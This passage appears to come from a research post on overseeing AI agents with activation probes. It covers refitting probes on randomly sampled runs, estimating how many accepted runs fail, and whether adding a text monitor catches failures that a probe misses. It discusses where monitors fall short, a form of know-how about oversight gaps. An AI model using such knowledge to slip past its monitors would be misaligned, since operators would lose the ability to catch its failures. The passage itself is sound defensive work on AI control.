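Another is to refit the probe regularly with new labels. Duan's retrained probes and those in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* are good evidence for refitting, but that paper reused its original labelled texts. For an agent, the new labels should come from a random sample of runs, including runs that raised no alarm. If the operator labels only the alarms, the new training data will leave out the failures the probe misses. Labelling a random sample of accepted runs also lets the operator estimate the failure rate among them. In the retry example, 100 accepted runs would contain about 12 failures. Finding no failures in a sample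 of 59 would show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of accepted runs fail.

A different kind of monitor can catch some of the failures that the probe misses. Suppose a text monitor in the retry example detects half of the 90 accepted failures and wrongly rejects 5% of the 665 successes. The share of failures among accepted runs then falls from 11.9% to 6.6%. If the text monitor misses the same failures as the probe, the share doesn't fall. The evidence on whether combining monitors helps is mixed. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a larger classifier beat either alone on recorded attacks, but Gao found no clear gain from combining hidden states with visible information for the browser agent. In Prasad and colleagues' work, Gemini with web search identified the 44% of false claims that the probes had missed, but using it for all the rewards would have cost about 90 times as much.
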